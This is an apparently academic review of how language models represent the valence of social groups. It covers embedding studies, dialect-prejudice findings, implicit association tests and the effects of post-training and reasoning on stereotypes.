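The same procedure would work with invented groups in place of zones. The model would write neutral text about two groups with made-up names, and researchers would add positive valence to its activations for one of them. They would then ask the model how friendly, honest, clever and religious each group is. This would resemble Yang and colleagues' experiments with inhabitants of made-up planets, in which people who had learned to like a group rated it as warmer and more moral but no more competent. If valence causes trait judgements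 in models as it does in people, ratings of friendliness and honesty should change most and ratings of religiousness hardly at all.

For real groups, the experiment needs ablation, because the question is whether the model already relies on valence. Removing valence altogether would damage the model's grasp of good and bad, so it would be better to give every group the same amount:

new h = h − (h · v − m)v

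Here m is the average valence projection over all the groups, and the change applies only to the tokens that name a group. If the model then describes the groups more similarly, its stereotypes depend partly on valence. The reverse test would be to equalise the groups on a trait direction w, after removing its overlap with valence (w − (w · v)v), and see whether the valence ratings converge.

| Equalising valence changes the traits | Equalising traits changes the valence ratings | Likely explanation |
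|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model's stereotypes follow from its evaluation |
| No | Yes | Its evaluation follows from its stereotypes |
| Yes | Yes | Each affects the other |
| No | No | The two are separate, or the model has other copies of the information |

The last row is the hardest to interpret because so much sentiment information survived the removal of one direction in Qwen3-4B. Researchers would need to intervene on several directions across many layers, and at later tokens as well as the group's name. They would also need random directions of the same size for comparison, and both base and post-trained versions of each model.

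Another control is for refusals to choose. BBQ is a set of questions about people in which one of the options is that the answer is unknown. Removing a "stereotype direction" may lower a model's bias score on BBQ simply by making the model choose "unknown" more often. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) therefore removes the part of the direction that affects the preference for "unknown" before intervening. Researchers experimenting on groups would need the same precaution, or they could mistake a more cautious model for one with weaker stereotypes.

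Political and religious Beliefs would suit the reverse test better than Warmth, because they overlap much less with valence. Little of Warmth may remain once that overlap is removed.

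## Does the valence come from attitudes in the training text or from accidents of word use?

A base model learns about social groups only from its training text, so a negative valence must come from that text, but the text need not be hostile. Suppose a newspaper reports week after week that refugees have drowned, gone hungry or lost their homes. Every article may be sympathetic, but the word "refugees" will appear mostly among unpleasant words, and a model trained on these articles could represent refugees as something bad.

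The right fix depends on where the valence comes from. If a model learned contempt from contemptuous writing, its developer could filter that writing out. If refugees score low because sympathetic reports describe their hardship, filtering out those reports would only leave the model with less information about their situation. If a low score comes from a quirk of the word used in the test, the developer should change the test.

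The simplest explanation is that people write what they think of a group and the model learns it. If so, the valence should be similar for different names for the group and vary with the writers' opinions. Other causes can produce the same score without any hostility in the text, and a suitable control can detect each one.

| Possible source of a low score | Example | Control that would expose it |
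|---|---|---|
| Semantic prosody, the colouring a neutral word gets from the words around it | "cause", which usually comes before something bad | Compare the group's name with non-social words that appear in similar company |
| Other meanings of the word | "dark" rooms, "fat" in food | Use several terms for each group |
| Definition | "poor" means having little money | Use the names of people instead of labels |
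| Rarity | An uncommon first name | Compare only terms of similar frequency |
| Reports of harm done to the group | "The refugees drowned" | Separate what happens to the group from what writers say about its character |

### What a program can learn from ordinary text

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), which introduced the WEAT, is the classic evidence that ordinary text is enough to teach these associations. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested GloVe vectors, one fixed vector per word, computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. They ran ten tests with word lists from research on people, and all ten gave the result that research would predict. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were (d = 1.50), as were musical instruments compared with weapons (1.53) and European American names compared with African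 American names (1.28 to 1.50, depending on the lists).

Finding a preference in text does not show that it got there because writers held it. Caliskan and colleagues point out that some associations reflect facts. In their study, the strength of the link between 50 occupation words and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* likewise found that changes in embeddings closely tracked demographic and occupational change. Researchers can check a link between "nurse" and "woman" against employment statistics, but they can't check valence this way because no statistic measures how pleasant a group is.

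The size of d is also a poor guide to how strongly writers feel. GloVe compresses its counts of neighbouring words into 300 numbers per word, and Caliskan and colleagues explain that this greatly amplifies associations that are weak in the raw counts. A large d also doesn't mean that the text is negative about either group. In Caliskan and colleagues' age test, d was 1.21 in favour of young people's names, but *ML-EAT* (2024) examined the cosines behind that figure and found that both sets of names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones.

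### Two hundred years of English books

If valence comes from social attitudes, it should be possible to trace it through history. In *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) used separate embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 1999, computed from about 850 billion words of English-language books. They represented each of 14 groups with a list of labels. For each of about 600 traits, they averaged the trait's cosine similarity to a group's labels and subtracted the same average for a comparison group. For example, they compared Black people with White people. They then took the ten traits with the largest difference and looked up how people today rate them, from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive).

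Over the whole period, the lowest averages were for Poor (−1.85), Black (−1.18), Hispanic (−0.63) and Irish (−0.45). The unfavourable traits for the three ethnic groups mostly concerned character, such as "deceitful", while many of those for Poor concerned competence, such as "helpless" and "weak".

From one decade to the next, at least half of the leading traits changed, but their average valence showed no significant trend for nine of the 14 groups. For example, the traits most distinctive of Black people included "lonely" and "helpless" in 1800 and "untidy" and "unruly" in 1950. The traits became less positive for four groups (Fat, Native American, Asian and Young) and more positive for Poor. The researchers found similar results in a smaller collection with a better balance of fiction and non-fiction.

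In successive surveys at Princeton, by contrast, students picked the traits they associated with ethnic groups, and the share choosing "lazy" for Black Americans fell from 75 per cent in 1933 to 11 per cent in the early 2000s. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that books reveal negativity that surveys miss, because people censor themselves in surveys and books are a more indirect measure.

If writers kept a general attitude toward a group and found new words for it, the group's valence would stay steady while its traits changed. Such a pattern would also mean that general valence is more than the sum of a fixed set of stereotypes. But the evidence for steadiness has weaknesses. Each decade's score depends on ten traits, so it is noisy, and with 20 decades a modest trend could easily go undetected. The ten traits are also extreme cases. Across all the traits, the associations of paired groups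 such as rich and poor people correlated at 0.65 on average, so the books used most traits to a similar degree for both. The ratings are also modern, and a word's connotations may have changed since 1800.

### The company a word keeps

Psychologists have shown that the words that usually appear near a word can affect how people react to it, even when they consider the word itself neutral. Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, give the example of "cause". People rate it 5.1 on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), but the nouns that most often follow it include "death", "damage" and "cancer". "Restore" also gets a nearly neutral rating, but it usually comes before words like "order", "confidence" and "health".

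They picked four near-neutral verbs that tend to appear with negative words (cause, commit, ease, peddle) and four that tend to appear with positive words (gain, guarantee, provide, restore). For comparison, they added eight verbs with matching ratings whose accompanying words did not differ in this way. In their second experiment, 89 students saw a verb for a fifth of a second and then classified a picture as positive or negative as fast as possible.

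| Average time to classify | Negative pictures | Positive pictures |
|---|---|---|
| After a verb with bad company | 582 ms | 613 ms |
| After a verb with good company | 628 ms | 576 ms |

The comparison verbs had no such effect, so small differences in rated pleasantness can't explain it. The effect was not reliably smaller than that of openly positive and negative verbs. An earlier experiment with 78 students, which used nouns instead of pictures, found the same pattern with smaller differences. Hauser and Schwarz conclude that exposure to biased word pairings may be enough to create an implicit bias. They concede that people's existing associations could instead shape how they use the verbs. Eight verbs are also a small sample of the language.

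Language models react to the same verbs in a similar way. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tended to pair verbs that usually appear in positive contexts, such as "provide", with pleasant words, and verbs that usually appear in negative contexts, such as "commit", with unpleasant words, although they gave the two sets similar ratings. A gap of similar size between two social groups is therefore weak evidence that a model learned an attitude toward people.

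A word can often appear near negative words without being negative itself. The verb "ease" appears near "pain" and "tension" because those are things people ease. "Paramedics" and "aid workers" also appear near negative words because their work is to help when bad things happen. A useful control for "aid workers" would be a non-social term from the same kind of article, such as "ambulance" or "field hospital". If that term scores just as low, the score probably reflects the subject matter rather than an attitude toward aid workers.

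However, semantic prosody isn't always accidental. If newspapers mention a suspect's ethnicity only when the suspect belongs to a minority, the minority's name will appear near "robbery" more often than the majority's. Each report may be accurate and free of insults, but the pattern comes from an editorial choice, which may well reflect an attitude. The comparison with non-social words shows how much of a score the subject matter could explain, but not why writers connect a group with that subject.

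### Other meanings, definitions and rare names

Ambiguous words are a simpler problem. In the historical study, "patient" appears among the leading traits for fat people in 1950 and 1990, and Charlesworth and colleagues think it refers to people in medical care. The raters presumably scored it as a virtue, which would have wrongly raised the group's score. Earlier in the period, the group's leading traits were "jolly", "merry" and "generous", because fatness suggested prosperity. Over the full 200 years, this gave fat people the highest average valence of all 14 groups (2.06).

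Using many labels for each group reduces the error from ambiguous words, because the labels are unlikely to share the same second meaning. Charlesworth and colleagues found that adding or dropping a single ambiguous label, such as "Black", changed their results little. Current language models should also be less prone to this error than older embeddings when a label appears in a sentence, since they compute different vectors for "dark" in "dark skin" and "dark alley". The risk remains in tasks that present words without context. Apsel and Jones suggest that this ambiguity may be one reason why reasoning before answering did not reduce models' bias about skin tone and weight, but they did not test this.

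Definitions require a different control. Replacing "poor people" with "low-income people" doesn't help, because the two labels mean the same thing and both are close to "poverty". Nicolas and Caliskan note that people's names are less likely to have definitional associations but may have more associations from other sources. A first name can suggest a person's age and class as well as ethnicity, and it may belong to a celebrity. Tests with names also can't replace tests with labels, since Nicolas and Caliskan found that patterns for surnames did not always match those for the corresponding group labels. Some groups, like the unemployed, have no typical names.

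Rarity is also a bigger problem for names, because a rare name's vector depends heavily on the few contexts it appears in. Nicolas and Caliskan cite earlier research that found more bias for less common names associated with ethnic groups. Caliskan and colleagues removed some African American names from their tests because GloVe's training text contained too few examples of them. They then removed the same number of European American names at random, which kept the lists equally long but did not make the remaining names equally common.

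Setting a minimum word frequency partly solves the problem. For example, *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* used only words that appeared at least 500 times. This excludes the least reliable vectors, but a word that appears 500 times may still differ systematically from one that appears 500,000 times. Matching names by frequency is better, but it tends to leave few to compare, because an unusual name has no common equivalent for the same group.

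### When the group is the victim

The hardest artefact to remove comes from reports of harm suffered by a group. When Charlesworth and colleagues used a list of about 14,000 words of all kinds instead of a list of traits, the words most distinctive of Black people included "slave", and many of those most distinctive of poor people were about ill health and dejection. An abolitionist pamphlet, a defence of slavery and a history book from 1990 would all put "Black" near "slave", whatever the writer thought of Black people.

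Restricting the list to traits does not fully solve this, because an embedding doesn't record who did what to whom. "Cruel" is one of the ten leading traits for Black people over the whole period. Some writers surely called Black people cruel, but others wrote about cruel slaveholders and cruel treatment, which would also link the word to Black people. "Lonely" and "helpless" may describe a person's suffering. "Deceitful" and "lazy" look more like plain disparagement. Charlesworth and colleagues did not test how much of the negativity comes from each kind of sentence.

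The usual controls do little to separate hostile attitudes toward a group from accounts of its mistreatment. Using several terms for the group doesn't help, even if they are matched for frequency, because "African Americans" appears in the same histories as "Black people". Using personal names helps only to the extent that writers describe the harm without naming individuals. A researcher would need to sort the sentences into those in which someone harms the group, those in which the group does harm, and those that describe its character. If leaving out the first kind raised the group's valence to that of other groups, the low valence would have come from accounts of mistreatment. If the valence stayed low because of the third kind, that would be much better evidence of hostile attitudes.

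### Tracing the scores back to the text

Researchers can also skip the vectors and count the words directly. Apsel and Jones, in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models* (2025), did this for the ten tests in the 2017 study. They used 67.2 million tokens from C4, an open collection of cleaned web pages. Their first measure is for direct co-occurrence, meaning that two words appear within five words of each other:

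score = log₂ [P(both words together) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

The score is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they do so twice as often. Apsel and Jones replaced negative scores with 0, which is also the score for words that never occur together. Their second score measures indirect co-occurrence, in which two words occur near the same words even if they seldom occur together, like "boat" and "ship". They replaced the cosine in the WEAT formula with each of these scores.

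Nine of the ten associations were significant in direct co-occurrence and five in indirect co-occurrence, and each was significant in at least one of the two. The table shows the effect sizes for some of the tests that used pleasant and unpleasant words.

| More pleasant vs less pleasant | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| White vs Black names (39 of each) | 0.92 | 0.91 |
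| White vs Black names (18 of each) | 0.82 | 0.54 (not significant) |
| The same 18 names, shorter lists of pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.63 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Young vs old people's names | 0.88 | 0.56 (not significant) |

The associations therefore appear in simple word counts, so a model can acquire them without complex processing. But the details don't suggest open hostility. In the largest test of names, both White and Black names appeared near pleasant words more often than near unpleasant ones, though the difference was larger for White names. White names also had higher scores with both kinds of word. In indirect co-occurrence, Black names were closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones, while White names were about equally close to both. Apsel and Jones suggest that people express praise directly and negativity more subtly, especially about marginalised groups.

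Rarity could explain the direct result even if people write about both groups in the same way. In an invented case with 80 pleasant and 80 unpleasant words, writers use two names in the same way, but one name is four times as common as the other. Both names appear near pleasant words at twice the rate expected by chance and near unpleasant words at the chance rate.

By chance, the common name would appear with each word 0.25 times. It appears once with each of 40 pleasant words, and each of these pairs scores log₂(1/0.25) = 2. The other 40 pleasant words score 0, so the average is 1. The name also appears with 20 unpleasant words, for an average of 0.5. The rare name would appear with each word 0.0625 times by chance. It appears with only 10 pleasant and 5 unpleasant words, and each of these pairs scores 4, so its averages are 0.5 and 0.25.

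| | Pleasant | Unpleasant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common name | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rare name | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Frequency alone produces this pattern here, and Apsel and Jones found the same pattern for White and Black names. They used the original lists of names, which nobody had matched for frequency, so frequency may explain their result too. A test with matched names would settle whether it does.

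Rarity explains the indirect result less easily, because that test compares pleasant and unpleasant words for the same names. But the result depends on which words stand for pleasant and unpleasant. For the same 18 names, the effect was 0.54 with the standard word lists and disappeared with the shorter ones. Some of the standard unpleasant words, such as "jail" and "poverty", are common in writing about racial inequality, including writing that condemns it. Apsel and Jones note that the effect could also have disappeared because the shorter lists have so few words.

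Researchers disagree about whether direct co-occurrence or indirect similarity between word vectors matters more. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) argues that direct co-occurrence measures the bias in a text more accurately, because vector similarity can bring in irrelevant concepts. On this view, the largest test shows that the web text was positive about Black names, but less so than about White ones. However, a language model learns from both direct and indirect patterns, so an auditor can't ignore the indirect ones.

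### What would settle causation

Finding an association in a text does not prove that a model learned it there. Apsel and Jones did not train a language model, and their sample was tiny compared with the training data of current models. Their study makes it plausible that word counts are the source, but it does not show which sentences are responsible.

A causal test would train copies of a small model on an open collection of text, varying the sentences about one group. The first copy's training text would omit sentences that disparage the group, and the second's would omit reports of harm done to it. The third's would omit the same number of sentences about the group, chosen at random, because any deletion makes the group's name rarer. If valence rose most in the first copy, disparaging sentences would be an important cause of the original score. If it rose most in the second, reports of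 harm would matter more. Each version would need several training runs, since models trained on identical text still differ by chance. The researchers should also measure valence before post-training, which could hide the differences.

Another experiment could swap the labels of two groups wherever the training text uses them for people, and leave other uses of the words unchanged. If each label then took on the other's valence, the labels' other meanings could not be the main cause. This would not separate hostility from reports of harm, so it would complement the deletions.

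### Differences that people's answers do not contain

Even a full account of the training text might not predict how a model portrays a group, because the model may exaggerate what it has learned. For example, in the inkblot study, Zhao and colleagues found stark and largely baseless differences between groups, which they call "stereotype hallucination". These differences should not appear if models simply reproduced the answers that real members of a group give.

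Some of the gap may come from the models' answers being less varied than people's, which was true in every condition, even at high temperature. If a model nearly always mentions solitude for introverts and crowds for extroverts, a classifier will sort its answers almost perfectly. People with the same stereotype will express it in dozens of ways, so their answers are harder to sort. The instructions may also have contributed, because they falsely stated that research had found significant differences between the groups, and a model may follow such a hint more literally than a person does.

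Zhao and colleagues tried to make the model's answers more individual. They gave GPT-4o mini a participant's descriptions of three images and asked it to predict that person's description of a fourth. The answers became more varied but were still much more alike than people's. In the abstract, they call this fine-tuning, which normally means further training, but in the methods section they describe only putting examples in the prompt. They also tested only direct descriptions, not predictions about groups, so the result doesn't show whether further training would reduce the exaggerated stereotypes.

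Zhao and colleagues' explanation still involves the training text, which they argue mostly preserves meanings that people have already agreed on and contains little of the variety in how individuals see something new. A model could therefore copy what people write about introverts and still be wrong about what introverts see. A mixture of copied stereotypes and repetitive answers might predict such consistent differences, but word frequency and ambiguity alone would not.

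The study measured how distinct the groups were. Two groups can be sharply distinct but equally well liked, so the study doesn't show whether models also exaggerate differences in valence. In the word networks of Abramski and colleagues, the answer differed between religions and ethnic groups.

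## Do neutral or favourable answers mean that negative valence is gone?

Most people use language models that have gone through post-training, which favours answers that raters approve of. A rater will mark down "Immigrants are lazy" but probably won't object when the cleaner in a story has a foreign name, since there is nothing wrong with any one such story. Post-training could therefore change how a model answers questions about a group but leave much of what it learned from text in place in other output, such as stories.

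When asked directly about social groups, the chatbots that Nicolas and Caliskan tested used more positive words than a base model did, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested moved toward neutral answers after reconsidering. To check for remaining negative valence, researchers give post-trained models indirect tasks that don't call for an opinion about a group.

### Models that pass explicit tests

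Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on the usual tests. It chose "not enough info" for 98 per cent of the BBQ questions that had no definite answer. Its writing about different groups was similar in sentiment, and its answers on 70 yes-or-no decisions about people hardly depended on their group.

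They then gave GPT-4 and seven other post-trained models the LLM Word Association Test, which they based on the Implicit Association Test. The model gets two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about family and half about work. It must write one of the names after each word. The score is

bias = share of Julia's words that are about family + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1

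The score uses the same formula as *MIST* and runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is fully stereotypical. Suppose there are seven family words and seven work words. The model gives Julia three family words and one work word, and gives Ben the other four family words and six work words. The score is then 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35.

In Bai and colleagues' example of this case, they divide by seven both times (3/7 + 6/7 − 1) and get 0.29. This is a slightly different formula, based on the share of family words that went to Julia. The two formulas agree when both names get the same number of words. Otherwise the earlier formula gives a score further from zero, and it can't be calculated if one name gets no words.

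Across 33,600 prompts, the models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, most strongly for race. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The bias was smaller when family names represented Black people, and there was none for Asian or Hispanic names. For sexual orientation, the bias favoured gay people.

The most extreme result is the hardest to interpret, because "black" and "white" are also colours. The test also allows no neutral answer, so its score measures how consistent an association is more than how strong it is. A model that leans only slightly toward "white" for pleasant words, but does so every time, scores 1, the same as a model with a strong preference.

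Only some of the 21 tests measure valence. Pairing "Black" with "horrible" comes close to an overall negative evaluation of Black people, while pairing boys with physics is a stereotype that need not involve disliking girls.

Bai and colleagues also designed a decision task in which the model writes short profiles of two people and then decides, for example, who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The decisions were again biased on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test. GPT-4 tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and White candidates for executive ones. It was much less biased when it judged one person at a time. For instance, it supported female students studying science 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities.

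When GPT-4 did both tasks in a row, each one-point rise in its word score multiplied the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group by about 2.7. Part of this link may come from consistency with the earlier answers. For example, a model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" may give Julia the wedding workshop to match. The decisions also closely mirrored the word lists, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the result applies to real use.

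### Favourable words about a group, unfavourable ones about its dialect

The best-known evidence of a gap between direct and indirect measures comes from older models. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) studied how models react to African American English, which Deas and McKeown call African American Language. The study adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers.

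The researchers gave the models tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", or versions of them in standard American English. Each prompt then continued with words like "tends to be", and the researchers compared the probabilities of various adjectives as the next word. These prompts never mentioned race. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models about African Americans by name.

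GPT-4's top adjectives for African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but for speakers of African American English they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted in 68.7 per cent of cases if the statement was in African American English and 62.1 per cent if it was in standard English.

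Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which was not trained with human feedback, to see what that feedback had changed. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gives the average favourability of the leading adjectives on a scale from −2 to +2.

| | GPT-3 (no human feedback) | GPT-3.5 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
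| African Americans, named in the prompt | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first row changed a lot, but the second did not change significantly. This is the clearest sign that post-training can make statements about a group much kinder without affecting judgements that depend on a cue to group membership. However, the two models compared probably differed in more than human feedback.

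The models might also have been reacting to unusual writing, whoever wrote it. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with text containing errors, and concluded that a general negative reaction to dialects or to non-standard text did not adequately explain the results. Unfamiliarity with African American English is another possible explanation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that standard English continuations were more predictable to six newer models than African American English ones, even when the preceding text was in African American English. But in Hofmann and colleagues' study, larger models processed the dialect better yet showed stronger prejudice against its speakers, which unfamiliarity alone would not predict.

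Training can also add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that the filters developers use to clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often rate mainstream English higher. If so, the second row of the table may reflect both what the model learned from text and a penalty added by later training.

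### Newer results on names and dialect

Later work suggests that naming a group in the prompt does not always make models more favourable towards it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate pairs of tweets with the same meaning on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated African American English less favourably, especially when they saw both versions at once, and labelling each tweet's dialect widened the gap. The gap should have shrunk if post-training had taught the models to be careful whenever a label appeared. However, the labels named a dialect and not a race, so they may not have triggered the caution that a racial label might.

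Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short biographies that differed only in the first name. All 19 judged people with typically Black names hireable more often than people with typically White names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But 18 of the 19 judged people with typically Black names self-disciplined less often, with an average gap of 6 points.

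Törnberg then compared texts in the two dialects. All 19 models were less likely to judge writers of African American English hireable, by 30.5 points on average, and 16 were less likely to judge them intelligent. The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone, but that question is partly about the conventions of formal writing, so the judgements of hireability and intelligence are better evidence of an unfavourable view of the writer. The comparisons used only 15 short introductions and 20 messages. Törnberg wrote these to include many features of the dialect, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary text.

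Törnberg attributes the hireability results to developers' focus on certain kinds of bias. Developers can easily spot a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", but not a penalty for dialect. Politeness alone doesn't easily explain the preference for Black names, because the prompts did not mention race and the model was judging an individual. The way the models treat names in hiring seems to have changed.

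### Dutch street language

Dialect studies can confuse a stereotype about who uses certain words with a negative evaluation of those people. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) measured both for Straattaal ("street language"), which emerged in Dutch cities among people of Surinamese, Moroccan, Turkish and Antillean descent. It mixes Dutch with words from other languages, such as *doekoe* for money.

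Seven models took a Dutch version of the LLM Word Association Test, in which they assigned Straattaal and standard Dutch words to a name like Mohamed or a name like Thomas. They also rated each variety from 0 to 100 on several scales. Eighty-three Dutch speakers did the same rating task, and another 40 took the word test. The last two columns of the table give the difference between the ratings of Straattaal and standard Dutch. Higher numbers mean that Straattaal was linked more closely with migrants or rated worse.

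| | Word test (−1 to 1) | Link with a migration background | Negative evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 45 | 44 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.05 | −18 | −10 |

Claude and GPT-5.1 linked Straattaal with migrants about as strongly as people did on the word test, but they evaluated it much less negatively. Their scores on that test may mostly reflect knowledge of who uses these words, which is a stereotype with some basis in fact.

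The difference in evaluation between models and people is smaller than it looks, because some prompts told the models to answer as a Straattaal user. These prompts made the models' evaluation 56 points more favourable than prompts without that instruction, while among people, users and non-users differed by only 21 points. Based on the published estimates, the models' average gap would be about 25 points without the instruction, still well below people's 44.

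People's answers on the word test raise doubts about whether it is implicit. In 100 of 160 completed tests, they assigned every word according to the stereotype. Oldenhof and colleagues think that participants noticed the two kinds of words and deliberately sorted them, rather than giving the fast, automatic responses that the Implicit Association Test is meant to capture. They conclude that the word test is indirect, because it does not ask for an opinion, but not necessarily implicit.

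The direct and indirect measures were more strongly correlated in models (0.58) than in people (0.19, between ratings and the Implicit Association Test). Oldenhof and colleagues suggest this could mean that models have no separate implicit attitude. But the human correlation was calculated across individuals, and the model correlation across seven models under three instructions. An instruction to answer as a Straattaal user lowered scores on both measures, which would produce some correlation by itself.

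### What happens when models reason first

Many current models write out their reasoning in intermediate steps before they answer. When people have time to reflect, they usually give answers closer to the values they profess. Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning has the same effect on models. They gave four model families the word association test on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without reasoning.

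| Mean bias | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The fall for GPT is harder to interpret than the fall for Claude. Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off within one model for Claude and for Gemini, but for GPT they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, which are different models and may differ in their training as well as in reasoning. The GPT scores they list by topic also average 0.59 and 0.19, not 0.41 and 0.13, though the proportional fall is nearly the same.

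The Llama result is probably weak evidence about reasoning. Its prompt included "let's think step by step" but also an instruction not to include any additional text, so the model could not write out any steps. Gemini is the real exception. Its bias nearly disappeared for age (from 0.87 to 0.10) but changed little for most other topics.

The averages also hide differences between stereotypes and valence. Six tests concern specific stereotypes about guilt, weapons, careers, science, power, and whether people with mental illness are dangerous. Eight others pair groups with plainly pleasant or unpleasant words, and the remaining one is about food. Averaging the published topic scores separately gives the following results.

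| | Claude, without → with reasoning | GPT, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Specific stereotypes | 0.70 → 0.04 | 0.74 → 0.14 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.58 → 0.31 | 0.54 → 0.29 |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the specific stereotypes on average but removed only about half of the valence bias. Part of the difference comes from the skin tone test, whose words are ambiguous. Without that test, the valence scores with reasoning fall to about 0.2 in both models, still higher than the scores for the specific stereotypes.

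A low average can also include strong biases in opposite directions. With reasoning, Claude linked fat people with pleasant words and thin people with unpleasant ones (−0.72), a much larger bias than it had without reasoning (−0.13). Its preference for young people over old people hardly changed (0.90 and 0.89).

### Did reasoning bring in learned norms?

In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones repeated the comparison using Hauser and Schwarz's verbs, such as "restore" and "cause", which models also tend to pair with pleasant or unpleasant words because of their semantic prosody. Reasoning did not significantly change the scores in any model family, and Claude and GPT scored slightly higher with it.

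If reasoning weakened all associations learned from word use, it should have weakened these too. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning instead draws on values from post-training. Developers train models not to link Black people with crime, but they don't train them to treat the verb "cause" neutrally. This would also explain why the well-known stereotypes about guilt and careers weakened most, and why the effect varied between companies, which train their models differently.

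That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A model that reasons about where to put "nightmares" can justify choosing "cause", because things do cause nightmares, but it is unlikely to find a good reason to give "wedding" to Julia rather than Ben. Reasoning could therefore weaken the social associations by exposing choices that have no sound basis, even if the model has no special norm about social groups.

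The models may also have recognised the task as a test of bias, since the Implicit Association Test is famous and the prompt was to write "Black" or "White" after words like "criminal". In that case, they could have divided the words evenly and scored zero, whatever associations they would show elsewhere. The second experiment also used only one set of eight verbs, so it could have missed a modest effect.

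A better control would use social groups that norms against prejudice don't cover, such as fans of two rival football clubs. If reasoning reduced bias only for groups that developers try to protect, learned norms would be the likely cause. Researchers could also check the reasoning text, where it is available, for mentions of fairness or of being tested.

### Base and instruction-tuned Chinese models

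Base models show more directly what post-training changes. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten base and instruction-tuned Chinese models complete sentences that began with "We" or "They". Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Some prompts also named one of 240 social groups. Automatic classifiers labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral.

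Nearly all the models wrote negative sentences about "them" more often than about "us". The gap was considerably larger in base models than in instruction-tuned models, whose odds ratios were often between 1.0 and 1.2. Even at 1.2, the effect is small. If 20 per cent of the sentences about "us" were negative, about 23 per cent of those about "them" would be.

Differences in toxicity were more persistent. The researchers scored the same sentences with a program that detects rude or disrespectful language, and the scores for "them" were higher in nearly all the models, including the instruction-tuned ones. The gaps were also small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In several models, toxicity was higher for the Chinese pronoun that refers only to women than for the default "they".

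So instruction tuning seems to reduce one sign of hostility more than another. But the models came from seven developers, and some of the difference between base and tuned models could be due to the developer. The main prompts also measured a general preference for "us" over "them". That preference would lower the valence of any group cast as "them", and it is separate from a negative view of one particular group.

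### Writing stereotypes and recognising them

In the tasks so far, models give a judgement or one word at a time. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as a high income, and left the model to supply the rest. Other models then extracted the character's religion, education, job and so on.

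The researchers looked for characteristics that occurred together unusually often. Their measure is

lift = share of characters with trait b among those with trait a / share of characters with trait b overall

They kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. For example, "Jewish" had a lift of 3.5 among high-income characters, meaning these characters were Jewish 3.5 times as often as characters in general. This association appeared in ten of the 23 models.

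A panel of 247 people in Britain rated how harmful each of 1,580 associations was as a stereotype, with about eight ratings for each. Every model produced 20 to 45 associations that the panel considered harmful. More capable models did no better, although Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7 per cent on the bias benchmark BBQ.

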